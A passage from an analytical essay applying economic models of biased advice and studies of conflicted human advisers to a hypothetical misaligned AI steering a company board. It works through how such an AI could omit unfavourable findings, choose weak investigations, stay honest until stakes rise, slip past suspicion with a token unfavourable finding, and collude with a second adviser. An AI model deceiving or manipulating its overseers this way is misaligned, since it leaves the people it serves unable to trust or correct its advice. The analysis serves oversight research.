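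The post also calls both predictions baseless and says evidence is already falsifying them. On persuasion, it cites an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. It also cites suicides that press and researchers have linked to conversations with chatbots. Neither quite tests the prediction about persuasion. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about earlier tests. The suicides involve the gravest possible harm, but they offer no comparison with a trained human, and it is hard to establish what the chatbot contributed. A better test would compare AI with trained persuaders when people have something to lose by being persuaded, as some later experiments do.

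### An adviser has no vote

The directors make the decisions, not the AI. How much this protects them depends on the difference between formal and real authority, which the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision and tends to go to whoever has the information.

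In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The boss investigates and learns what each project is worth with probability E. The subordinate does so with probability e. If the boss learns, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns, he recommends the one he likes best and she approves it, because their interests overlap enough to make that better than nothing. If neither learns, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

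(1 − E) × e.

The directors are in the boss's position here. If they can work out the best option for themselves in 20% of decisions and the AI can in 95%, the AI has no vote but has real authority over 76% of decisions (0.8 × 0.95).

The directors could investigate more, but the model also gives a reason why they might not. Let B be what the best project is worth to them, and let α be the chance that the adviser's favourite is just as good for them (otherwise it is worth nothing). A small increase in E then gains them B × (1 − αe) per unit, before the cost of investigating. With α at 0.9, that is 0.55B if the adviser knows the answer half the time, but only about 0.15B, roughly a quarter as much, if it knows the answer 95% of the time. So a sensible board will check less as its adviser becomes more capable, even if the adviser's aims are no closer to its own.

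The subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model is self-interested but fairly harmless, since the worst he recommends is a project that does nothing for the boss. A misaligned adviser might recommend a disaster. Suppose a good recommendation earns the company $10 million and a bad one loses it $30 million. On average, following the adviser is better than doing nothing if more than 75% of its recommendations are good. An adviser that steered the board into a disaster on one decision in ten would still earn the company an average of $6 million per decision, so a board that judged it by average results would keep it.

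Narayanan and Kapoor already expect that a human who must approve every step will end up doing so without real scrutiny. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads an interview with Narayanan as describing a foreseeable future in which chief executives could hand most or all of their big decisions to AI "oracles". If that reading is right, the executives would keep all their formal authority but lose much of their real authority.

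Formal authority is still worth having, because the directors can commission their own survey or stop consulting the AI at any time, and it cannot prevent them. But they need a reason to do so, and the most likely reason is that its advice has turned out badly.

### Events can prove an adviser wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try out AI on small matters before they trust it with large ones. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it, so a system that fails in such ways would never be trusted with consequential decisions.

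One real example is a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One of the signs it relied on was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem.

Hospitals could discover this by counting the patients who had sepsis and comparing the total with the tool's alerts. A board cannot check its advice as easily. If it rejects the plant, it never learns what the plant would have earned. If it approves, it may wait years for a result, which may be misleading. The site has flooded twice in thirty years, a chance of about one in fifteen each year, so the plant has about a 70% chance of running for five years without a flood. In that case the directors will conclude that they had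 good advice, although the briefing left out a finding that should have changed their votes.

Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of self-driving cars with social media helps to explain the difference. When a self-driving car hurts someone, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute which harms social media's recommendation algorithms caused. Narayanan and Kapoor write that some uses of AI will be like transport and others like social media. Advice on large, one-off decisions seems closer to social media.

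If, as they predict, nobody can forecast much better than trained people already do, an adviser can't plan far ahead either, which strengthens this limit. It might predict how a vote on Thursday will go, but not what the vote will lead to in ten years. The same unpredictability would also weaken the limit, though, because a bad result would be even less evidence of steering.

That prediction now looks doubtful. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models already beat the median public forecaster. The institute's trend line projects that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that they already have, based largely on people's claims that their AI forecasters are beating prediction markets and the stock market, though it acknowledges that one such record could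 be luck. Matching the best forecasters would not by itself refute the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform them, but the gap has closed quickly.

Trials on small matters also fail to catch a system that behaves well until the stakes are high. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem that developers already test for and that AI can help solve. They also argue that people looking for deception have advantages, such as being able to examine a system's internals. How reassuring this is depends on how well those tests work on a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

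### Large decisions are slow and often reversible

A chemical plant takes years to survey, license, finance and build, and each stage gives someone a chance to raise concerns about a nearby river. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing AI systems so that people can reverse what the systems do. They also expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, and the gains took nearly forty years to appear in productivity figures.

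Stages help only if somebody uses them to look beyond the original briefing. Decisions also become harder to reverse as the board spends more. The board in the example has already spent $20 million, and once it has poured the foundations, an accurate flood report may lead it to build a wall instead of moving the plant.

Alexander objects that institutions don't control the pace as firmly as this suggests. A doctor can ask ChatGPT a question without waiting the years a hospital may spend deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. He also mentions reports that AI may have supplied the formula for the American tariffs of April 2025, which the government denies.

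In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor object to figures of this kind. They point out that when an American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, it counted tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of the doctors surveyed asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor say most doctors know the difference between asking for a second opinion and handing over the decision.

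The two sets of figures measure different things, and neither shows how often a doctor changed a decision because of the AI's answer. But both sides are describing advice, and a misaligned adviser would exert its influence through uses such as second opinions. Low use would limit that influence. Caution about delegating decisions would limit it less, because advice can affect decisions that people still make themselves.

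Slow adoption also protects people only until they have adopted the system. Kapoor and Narayanan made a similar point about misuse in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026. The writer Derek Thompson had accepted their view that AI would change the labour market slowly, but not their view of the risks. They replied that these are separate arguments, because an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The same is true of an adviser already in use, which can affect a decision in the time it takes to read a memo.

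Alexander also raises the possibility that very capable AI could help weaken the limits themselves, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The adviser in the boardroom could do this through ordinary advice. If the directors asked how to approve projects faster, it could recommend dropping the independent flood review, and it might be right that the review is usually a waste of time. People have good reasons to ask such questions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want institutions to reform and ask whether regulators could make drug testing faster. A limit can therefore be external to an AI, as the guide says, and still depend on what the AI advises people to do about it.

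### Other people and other machines

The directors can also consult other advisers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected advanced AI to take the form of many separate services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources, instead of a single agent with its own plans. People could put the same question to several systems with different designs and training, and have them criticise one another's answers. Drexler argued that overseers could readily prevent such systems from colluding.

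A second AI would help catch omissions, the hardest kind of slant to detect. A person needs days to read several hundred pages and find what a briefing has left out. A second AI could do it in minutes and report that the floods are missing. It might not need to be as capable as the first. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of promising ideas for control includes having simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

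The benefit depends on the checks being independent. Suppose five reviewers examine every proposal before the vote, and each catches a bad one only 40% of the time. If they work independently, a bad proposal gets past all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so together they catch about 92% of bad proposals.

Now suppose that all five read the same AI briefing instead of the file, and that each still catches 40% of bad proposals. If the briefing alone determines whether they notice the problem, they will all catch it or all miss it, so 60% of bad proposals get through, the same as with one reviewer. If the reviewers think independently about half of the proposals and follow the briefing on the other half, about 34% get through. A briefing that leaves out the floods could make every reviewer worse, and more than 60% would then get through if they relied on it alone.

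Using different reviewers won't help much if they all consult the same model. If a few companies supply most of the models, a company's engineers, bank, insurer and regulator may all be reading summaries with the same omission. This partly supports a criticism by the law professor Paul Ohm, who reviewed Narayanan and Kapoor's work for Jotwell, an online law journal, in June 2026. Ohm largely agrees with them and thinks the burden of proof lies with those who claim that AI is unlike any earlier technology, but he wanted more on how AI strengthens companies that are already too powerful.

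### What happens after a failed attempt

An adviser may also be able to try more than once. With five independent checks, a single attempt has about an 8% chance of success, but thirty attempts have about a 91% chance of producing at least one success. But an adviser that kept trying until it succeeded would fail about twelve times first, on average, and each failure would give the overseers an opportunity to stop it.

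The adviser's chance of success then depends largely on how the overseers interpret those failures. If they treat each one as an error, they will correct the briefing and keep using the system, so the adviser gets its thirty attempts. If they treat the first as evidence of intent and stop using the system, its overall chance of success stays at 8%. If they stop after the third, the chance is about 22%.

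Twelve omissions that all favour approval should raise suspicion about an adviser. If honest omissions were equally likely to favour either side, the chance of all twelve favouring approval would be 1 in 4,096, although a system with an innocent bias towards optimism could produce the same pattern. Someone also has to record the omissions in one place, because twelve committees that each catch one omission won't see the pattern.

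Sharing a briefing makes this worse. The overseers are more likely to approve a bad proposal, and they lose most of the failed attempts that could have warned them about the next one. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the adviser fails less than once, on average, before it succeeds.

People have responded to real failures in different ways. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence, and was heading for closure. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, declared itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. According to Alexander, the company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people went on using it to check facts. Both failures were obvious, whereas a missing sentence about floods looks like ordinary carelessness, and a board would probably just ask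 for a corrected draft.

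## What formal models say about biased advice

A board that asks for a corrected draft treats the missing floods as an accident. It could instead assume that anything the adviser leaves out would have hurt the adviser's case. Economists have studied this policy since the early 1980s, and under the right conditions it protects the board completely.

Formal models of biased advice are small games between an adviser, who has information, and a listener, who makes the decision. In most of them, the listener knows what the adviser wants and reasons without error. The overseers of a misaligned AI might not know that it wants anything, so each result is reassuring only to the extent that its assumptions about the listener hold for them.

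### Why silence can be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about it, but he can be as vague as he likes. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. Vagueness can only lower the price, so he does best to state the true number.

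Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. He can show or hide each piece but can't falsify any. Buyers who can tell that he is hiding something assume the worst about it, so he shows them everything.

To apply this to the chemical plant, suppose five of the ten findings favour it and five count against it. Each finding has a 60% chance of being favourable if the plant is a good investment and a 40% chance if it is a bad one, independently of the others. A favourable finding is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the plant is good, and an unfavourable one is 1.5 times as likely if it is bad. The directors start by giving the plant a 50% chance of being a good investment, or odds of 1 to 1. If they read all ten findings, the findings cancel out and they stay at 50%.

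Now the AI shows only the five favourable findings. A trusting board assumes these are all the evidence, so it multiplies its odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and becomes 88% confident that the plant is good. If a good plant earns $10 million and a bad one loses $30 million, as in the earlier example, the board should approve if its confidence is above 75%, so it approves the plant.

A board that knows there were ten findings, and that the AI wants the plant, can reason like Grossman's buyers. The AI would have shown any other favourable finding, so the missing five must all be unfavourable. The board's estimate goes back to 50%, so the omission gains the AI nothing, even though no director has opened the file.

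This protection weakens if the briefing is too short to hold everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman then shows the most favourable pieces, and the buyer can conclude only that the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. If the briefing has room for only five of the ten findings and all five are favourable, the directors learn that at least five of the ten were favourable, but not exactly how many. This would happen 83% of the time for a good plant and 37% of the time for a bad one, so the directors should be 69% confident that the plant is good.

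Over many such briefings, 69% of the plants would be good investments, so the AI isn't fooling the directors on average. But the directors need a 75% chance to invest, so they reject every plant that comes with this briefing. Their scepticism keeps out the bad plants, but it also keeps out good ones, because they turn down even plants with ten favourable findings out of ten, which would have a 98% chance of being good investments.

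The board could reserve half the space for objections, but the AI would still choose them, and only someone who had read the file could tell whether it had picked weak ones.

### When the listener doesn't know what the adviser knows

A witness who says "I don't recall" may be hiding something or may really have forgotten. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this kind of doubt lets an adviser withhold some information without being penalized. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise argues that the reasoning that forces Grossman's seller to be open fails when listeners are unsure what the speaker knows.

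Suppose half of all riverside sites flood, and the AI shows the directors a clean flood survey if it has one but hides a bad one. If the directors are certain that it has a survey, they can infer from its silence that the site floods. If they think there is only a 50% chance that it has one, its silence raises their estimate of flooding from 50% to 67%. If they think the chance is 20%, their estimate rises only to 56%.

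Unlike most listeners, overseers of an AI can keep a record of every document they gave it. The record wouldn't show what the AI noticed in those documents, such as a connection between the plant's permit and two others that the regulator refused. But a very capable AI probably notices most things, so overseers should be more suspicious if it doesn't mention such a connection.

Even a board that doesn't know how many findings there were can protect itself fairly well. Suppose the directors think there were either five findings or ten, with equal probability, and that the AI shows every favourable finding and hides the rest. After seeing five favourable findings, they should be only 57% confident. Getting exactly five favourable findings is much more likely with ten findings than with five, so the AI is probably hiding five others. To reach 75% confidence, the directors would have to be about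 90% sure beforehand that there were only five findings.

The larger danger is that overseers never think to ask what is missing. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist some of whose customers are unaware that the product might have a harmful effect. The more of these customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose the effect. Similarly, a director who has never thought about water permits will draw no conclusion from a briefing that doesn't mention them.

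*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of whether people are as sceptical as the theory requires. In a simple game, one player had private information and could disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback.

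A little scepticism may not protect the board. If the directors guess that two of the five missing findings were unfavourable and the other three didn't matter, they end up at 77% and still approve the plant. They also get little of the feedback that made people in the laboratory more sceptical, because a board may vote on a new plant only once in several years. An AI trained on a vast amount of writing about how people behave could probably predict the directors' reaction at least as well as the laboratory players did.

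### Advice that nobody can check

These results apply to facts that somebody could look up. The directors can't look up whether three plants with different river water are good evidence about their own plant. Grossman recognised this difficulty, noting that a doctor might have to give a patient four years of medical training to explain his contribution to ulcer research. The doctor could much more easily say that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world, but the patient can't verify that.

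When buyers can't verify quality, Grossman's remedy is a warranty against something they can observe, such as a breakdown. An AI has no money of its own, so the company that supplies it would have to back any warranty on its advice. A warranty would give the company a good reason to look for misaligned aims, but it wouldn't change the aims of a system that didn't care about the company's money.

Economists call a claim that costs nothing to make and that nobody can verify "cheap talk". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed how much a biased adviser can convey this way to a listener who knows about the bias. The adviser in effect reports only the range in which the truth lies, and never the exact value. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in part of the original proof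 and repaired them, and the theorem itself stands.)

Suppose the board must choose how much to spend on the plant, from nothing to $100 million, and every amount in that range is equally likely to be the best one. The AI knows the best amount but always wants the board to spend $5 million more, which is a bias of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount it wants.

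If the directors believed exact figures, the AI would add $5 million to each of them. They would learn to subtract $5 million, so it would add $10 million, and so on until the figures meant nothing. Broad categories can survive this, because exaggerating would take the board much further than the AI wants. With this bias the AI can convey at most three different messages:

| Best amount ($ million) | Message | The board spends ($ million) |
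| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 13.3 | "low" | 6.7 |
| 13.3 to 46.7 | "medium" | 30 |
| 46.7 to 100 | "high" | 73.3 |

For example, if the best amount is $40 million, the AI would like the board to spend $45 million. The board will spend $30 million if the AI reports "medium" and $73.3 million if it reports "high". Since $30 million is closer to $45 million, the AI truthfully reports "medium".

In general, N different messages are possible only if

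2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1,

where b is the bias. With b at 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four. With b at 0.25, it is already 1 for two messages, so the AI can convey nothing. A bias of $25 million therefore makes its advice worthless, even though both sides agree that the board should spend more when the best amount is higher.

A known bias of $5 million also does surprising damage. Without any advice, the board would spend $50 million and miss the best amount by about $29 million (as a root mean square). With the three messages, it still misses by about $13 million. If it let the AI set the amount, it would miss by only $5 million. The economist Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that a decision maker can often do better by delegating a decision than by asking for advice. But this makes sense only if the decision maker knows the bias is small, and the AI would no longer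 be just an adviser.

An adviser that wants the plant approved regardless of the facts has even less influence in this model. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare explain that if an adviser's preferences don't depend on the truth, in equilibrium (when each side is doing the best it can given what the other does) the adviser must be indifferent among all the messages it sends. If one message made approval more likely, the AI would send it every time, and the directors would learn to ignore it. Unsupported claims therefore can't win over directors who know that the AI would recommend any plant.

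*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports laboratory tests in which players conveyed less information as their interests diverged, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but still revealed somewhat more of the truth than the model predicts. A dislike of lying might explain this. Whether an AI would show the same restraint depends on its training.

### Choosing what to investigate

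An adviser can also influence which facts anyone discovers. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows how much this can sway even a perfectly rational listener.

"Bayesian Persuasion" describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result truthfully. With no investigation, the judge would convict nobody, and with a perfect investigation, she would convict the 30% who are guilty.

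If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates all 30 of them and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she knows that each of the 60 people it implicates is 50% likely to be guilty. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60.

In the boardroom example, the AI might recommend which engineering study to commission. The directors start out 50% confident that a plant is good and need to be 75% confident to approve it, so the AI would recommend a study that every good plant and a third of bad plants would pass. Of 60 proposals, half of them good, 30 good plants and 10 bad ones would pass. The board would approve all 40, instead of the 30 it would approve with a perfect study. The board only breaks even at 75%, so the study is worth nothing to it on average, while a perfect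 study would have been worth $5 million per proposal.

The model gives the adviser sole control over the investigation, so the directors can avoid this by choosing the study themselves or commissioning another. But they would need to know that the first study was weak. If they believed that only one bad plant in ten could pass it, a pass would make them 91% confident that the plant was good, and they would see no reason to pay for another study.

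### Good advice as an investment

A long record of good advice may not settle whether to trust an adviser. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models a listener who doesn't know whether the adviser is a friend, who shares the listener's aims, or an enemy, who has opposite ones. An enemy can gain by giving accurate advice for a while, because this makes the listener more likely to believe a lie when more is at stake.

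Suppose a hostile AI gains 1 point by misleading the board on a routine matter and 30 by misleading it about the plant, and the board will stop listening after one proven deception. If the board is sure to catch a deception, the AI will advise honestly until the plant comes up, since otherwise it would give up 30 points for 1. If the chance of being caught is below one in thirty, the AI does better to mislead the board on the routine matter too. The chance to mislead the board about the plant later therefore keeps the AI's routine advice honest only if somebody checks that advice.

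If the directors are 90% sure at the start that the AI is a friend, and an enemy would also have given fifty good briefings, they should still be only 90% sure after receiving them. If an enemy would instead have slipped up detectably in one briefing out of ten, fifty good briefings would raise their confidence above 99.9%. A good record is therefore strong evidence against a careless or impatient enemy, but not against a patient one.

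This complicates the precaution of resetting the AI after each question. A system whose goals extend only to the present vote gains nothing from future trust, so it has no reason to behave well until a bigger decision comes up, and it might mislead the board immediately. That could still be better for the overseers, who would find out while using it for small decisions.

Overseers can also make an honest AI's advice worse by treating every recommendation to build as a sign of misalignment. If the AI needs to stay trusted, it may then recommend against building a good plant. Training that penalised suspicious-looking recommendations could have the same effect.

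### When a second adviser helps

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that competition between advisers can substitute for scepticism. Suppose a second AI has read the same file but wants the board to reject the plant. The first AI presents the five favourable findings, and the second presents the five unfavourable ones. A board that believes both without questioning their motives ends up at 50%, just as if it had read the whole file. This requires only that the directors can take in ten findings and that each side has an adviser with a reason to present its share.

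Two advisers who want the same thing don't help in this way, because neither has a reason to mention the floods. The problem is similar for judgments that nobody can check. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan had a decision maker consult two fully informed experts, one after the other. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker never gains by consulting both. A board with one adviser that wants to spend $5 million too much and another that wants to spend $10 million too much might as well listen only to the less biased one. If the experts have opposite biases, a second opinion always helps, but they still don't reveal everything in a single round. They can if rebuttal is allowed. This arrangement resembles the debates between AI systems that researchers have tested with human judges.

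*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Marco Battaglini, 2002) shows how to get the whole truth from two biased advisers when a decision has more than one part. Suppose the board must choose the size of the plant and the height of its flood wall. One AI wants the plant bigger than it should be but agrees with the board about the wall. The other wants the wall too high but agrees about the size. The board can ask the first only about the wall and the second only about the size, and each does best by telling the truth, however strong its bias on the other question.

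This works only if the board knows what each adviser wants and the advisers don't cooperate. Each adviser controls the answer that the other cares about, so both can gain by trading favours. Suppose each wants its favourite quantity to be 10 units above the best level, and loses the square of every error. If both are honest, each loses 100. If each adds 5 units to its own answer as a favour to the other, each loses only 50, 25 on the wall and 25 on the size, but the board's loss rises from 0 to 50. Two systems that could predict each other well might do this without exchanging a message.

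Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) showed in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that when disclosing information is costly, adding advisers can leave a decision maker worse off, even if the advisers have opposing interests and don't collude. Space in a two-page briefing is one such cost. Each adviser expects the others' messages to bring the decision maker closer to the truth anyway, so it may leave disclosure to them. When hiding information is the costly choice, the effect reverses, because an adviser gains little by hiding something that others will probably reveal. A board that adds a second AI would therefore do well to make omissions costly first, for example by auditing briefings and replacing any system that leaves out something important.

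How overseers divide the evidence among advisers also matters. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl studied cheap talk from several advisers who each hold a different but related piece of information. With a single listener, their advice conveys no information, but with several listeners it can convey everything they know. If the same holds for AI advisers, an overseer who gave each of five AIs a fifth of the file might learn less than one who gave the whole file to a single AI.

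### An adviser that reasons better than its listener

All these models assume the listener has abilities that directors may lack. Grossman's buyers can follow a chain of reasoning through a hundred possible numbers of apples. The judge knows exactly how often the investigation implicates innocent people. Listeners also know every option open to them, so the models don't cover an adviser that never mentions building on higher ground.

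The listeners in these models also usually know which way the adviser leans, and they need to know this to correct for its bias. If the directors know that the AI favours the plant, they can treat missing findings as bad news about the plant. If they think the AI is as likely to oppose the plant as to favour it, missing findings could be good or bad news. They may also have good reason to think the AI is probably honest, in which case treating every omission as deliberate would lead them to reject a lot of good advice.

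An AI that reasons better than the directors could take advantage of this. Suppose the directors are 99% sure that it is honest and picks five of the ten findings at random, and think there is a 1% chance that it favours the plant and shows the five best. Five random findings would all be favourable only about 4% of the time, compared with about 60% for the five best. An entirely favourable briefing should therefore raise their suspicion from 1% to 12%, which might be enough to make somebody open the file.

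A clever adviser would foresee this and include one of the unfavourable findings. A random selection would contain four favourable findings and one unfavourable one about 17% of the time, and a crudely biased selection would do so about 18% of the time. Because these rates are so close, the directors would stay about 99% sure that the AI was honest. Their confidence in the plant would be 77%, just enough to approve it.

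## Human advisers with interests of their own

Clients usually can't tell when an expert has steered them, so steering is hard to measure. Economists have measured it by comparing ordinary cases with ones where the expert has no reason to steer or the client knows as much as the expert.

An estate agent selling her own home has no client to mislead. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared such sales with those that agents handled for clients. After controlling for observable differences, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

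The agent's pay explains why. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is about $11,000. If the total commission is 6% and the agent personally keeps 1.5%, holding out for the better offer earns the client about $10,300 and the agent $165. To earn that $165, she has to arrange more viewings and risk losing the sale, so she does better to tell the client to accept a decent early offer, even though she waits when selling her own house.

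The damage is limited because the agent and the client both want the house sold at a good price. The client's knowledge also limits it, since Levitt and Syverson found larger distortions where the agent had a greater information advantage. The 3.7% price gap may also overstate the effect of advice, because agents may own better houses in ways that sales records don't show, or may work harder to sell their own. The difference in selling effort wouldn't apply to an AI that only gives advice.

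### Auditors with the wrong portfolios

In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) observed advice directly by sending trained auditors to financial advisers around Boston. The auditors posed as ordinary customers with retirement savings to invest. Schoar (2015) told the *Middle Class Economics Forum* that the auditors made more than 250 visits.

The auditors brought different portfolios and beliefs. Some wanted to chase funds that had recently done well, a mistake that suits advisers because it gives them something to sell. Others held too much stock in the company they worked for. Honest and greedy advisers would both tell these clients to sell, so we can't use that advice to tell them apart. A third group already held a diversified set of low-cost index funds, as textbooks recommend, and an adviser who cared only about the client would have left those funds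 alone.

Advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of the sessions. In half of all sessions, they pushed hard for actively managed funds, which charge higher fees. They pushed these funds even on clients who arrived with the textbook portfolio. They often reinforced mistaken beliefs that helped them sell, and usually played down fees if they mentioned them. Most of this is selective advice, so a fact-checker might have found few false statements.

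Advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the client's interest, were less likely than those registered only as brokers to recommend leaving index funds or to encourage clients' misconceptions. The duty may have caused this, or more scrupulous people may choose jobs that carry it. The auditors never invested any money, so the study shows what advisers recommended, not how many real clients would have followed the advice.

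Advisers who profit from bad advice may still believe it. In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (2021), Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero found that Canadian advisers invested their own money much as they told clients to. They chased returns and bought expensive active funds, and continued to do so after leaving the industry. Commissions may favour people who already believe in the products. If so, the profession's advice would lean toward expensive funds even though few advisers were deliberately steering clients. Training could bias an AI's advice in a similar way, by rewarding advice that happened to serve some end. The estate agents' behaviour is harder to explain by sincere belief, because they treated their own homes differently from their clients'.

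### When the patient is a doctor

Obstetricians often earn more from a caesarean section than from a vaginal birth, and most mothers can't judge whether they need one, though some can because they are physicians. Using birth records from California and Texas, Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, compared the care of physician mothers with that of similar mothers who were not physicians. For California, a contractor matched mothers' names against a list of practising physicians.

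Physicians giving birth were about 10% less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers. For example, if 30 in 100 comparable mothers had the operation, about 27 in 100 physicians would. Physicians' choice of hospital or obstetrician explained only a quarter of the difference.

Johnson and Rehavi tried to separate the effect of money from any greater dislike of surgery among physicians. They looked at hospitals owned by health maintenance organisations, insurers that provide care themselves and so have little to gain from an extra operation. In the 2013 version of the paper, they reported that the obstetrician's financial incentives had little effect on the caesarean rate of mothers who were physicians and a large effect on that of other mothers. If dislike of surgery were the whole explanation, the incentives shouldn't matter much to either group. Physicians also had better health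 outcomes, which suggests that some of the extra operations did the other mothers no good.

A patient who is a physician might reject a weak recommendation, or the obstetrician might not make one to a colleague. Researchers can't tell from the records which happened, but either would protect the patient. If an adviser were far more capable than anyone on the board, no director would know enough to be protected in this way, and researchers couldn't measure the adviser's bias by comparing informed directors with uninformed ones.

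In these records, most mothers would have had the same kind of birth whoever they were. Perhaps three births in a hundred went differently, presumably ones where doctors could easily justify either performing a caesarean or not. An adviser would similarly find it hard to steer a board on most of its decisions if most are clear, but the decision about the plant could be one of the few that are close.

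### Telling the client about the conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies against conflicts of interest rely on disclosure.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had participants guess how much money was in jars of coins. Participants saw each jar briefly from a distance and got help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were accurate, and others earned more when the guesses were high. In some rounds, the participants learned how their adviser was paid.

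People who knew about the adviser's conflict of interest still didn't discount the advice enough, and disclosure also made the advice more biased. Cain and colleagues attributed the added bias partly to advisers exaggerating to make up for the discount they expect, and partly to advisers feeling that biased advice is more morally acceptable once the listener has been warned.

Together these two effects can leave the listener worse off. Suppose a jar holds $20. Without disclosure, the adviser says $24, and the listener takes off $1 and guesses $23. With disclosure, the adviser says $28, and the listener takes off $3 and guesses $25, which is further from the truth even though the listener was more sceptical.

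Later experiments had mixed results. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers again found that strategic exaggeration and moral licence could make advice more biased. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran six experiments and found that disclosure could lower people's trust in advice yet increase the pressure to follow it, because some felt obliged to help the adviser get paid. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy used coin jars again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

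Experiments at other laboratories found that feedback, sanctions or social norms reduced the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-wrote the original study, so he has a stake in this. Germany made financial advisers explain in detail, at the start of a session, how they earn their money. According to Schoar, this had no noticeable impact, because it is easy to overwhelm a customer with information. So disclosure doesn't always backfire, but it looks like weak protection by itself.

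Moral licence might not influence an AI, and directors may feel less obliged to please a machine. But any adviser that predicts how its listeners will discount its advice could still exaggerate strategically. A more basic problem is that the company supplying the AI can't disclose an aim it doesn't know about.

### Does a cleverer agent cost more?

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described scenarios in which people gradually lose control to AI systems that don't quite share their goals. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson argued that these are ordinary agency failures, and that the large economic literature on such failures gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, or to expect losses to keep growing as agents become more intelligent. He gave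 the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs someone to manage the kingdom, and wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a smarter agent.

The usual measure of these losses is the agency rent, which is what an agent earns beyond the amount needed to get the job done. For example, a board hires a consultant to survey a site. Careful work costs her $3,000 in time and effort and produces a report that holds up 90% of the time. Careless work costs her nothing and produces one that holds up 60% of the time. The board can't watch her work and can't fine her, so it pays a bonus w only if the report holds up. She will be careful if

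0.9w − 3,000 ≥ 0.6w,

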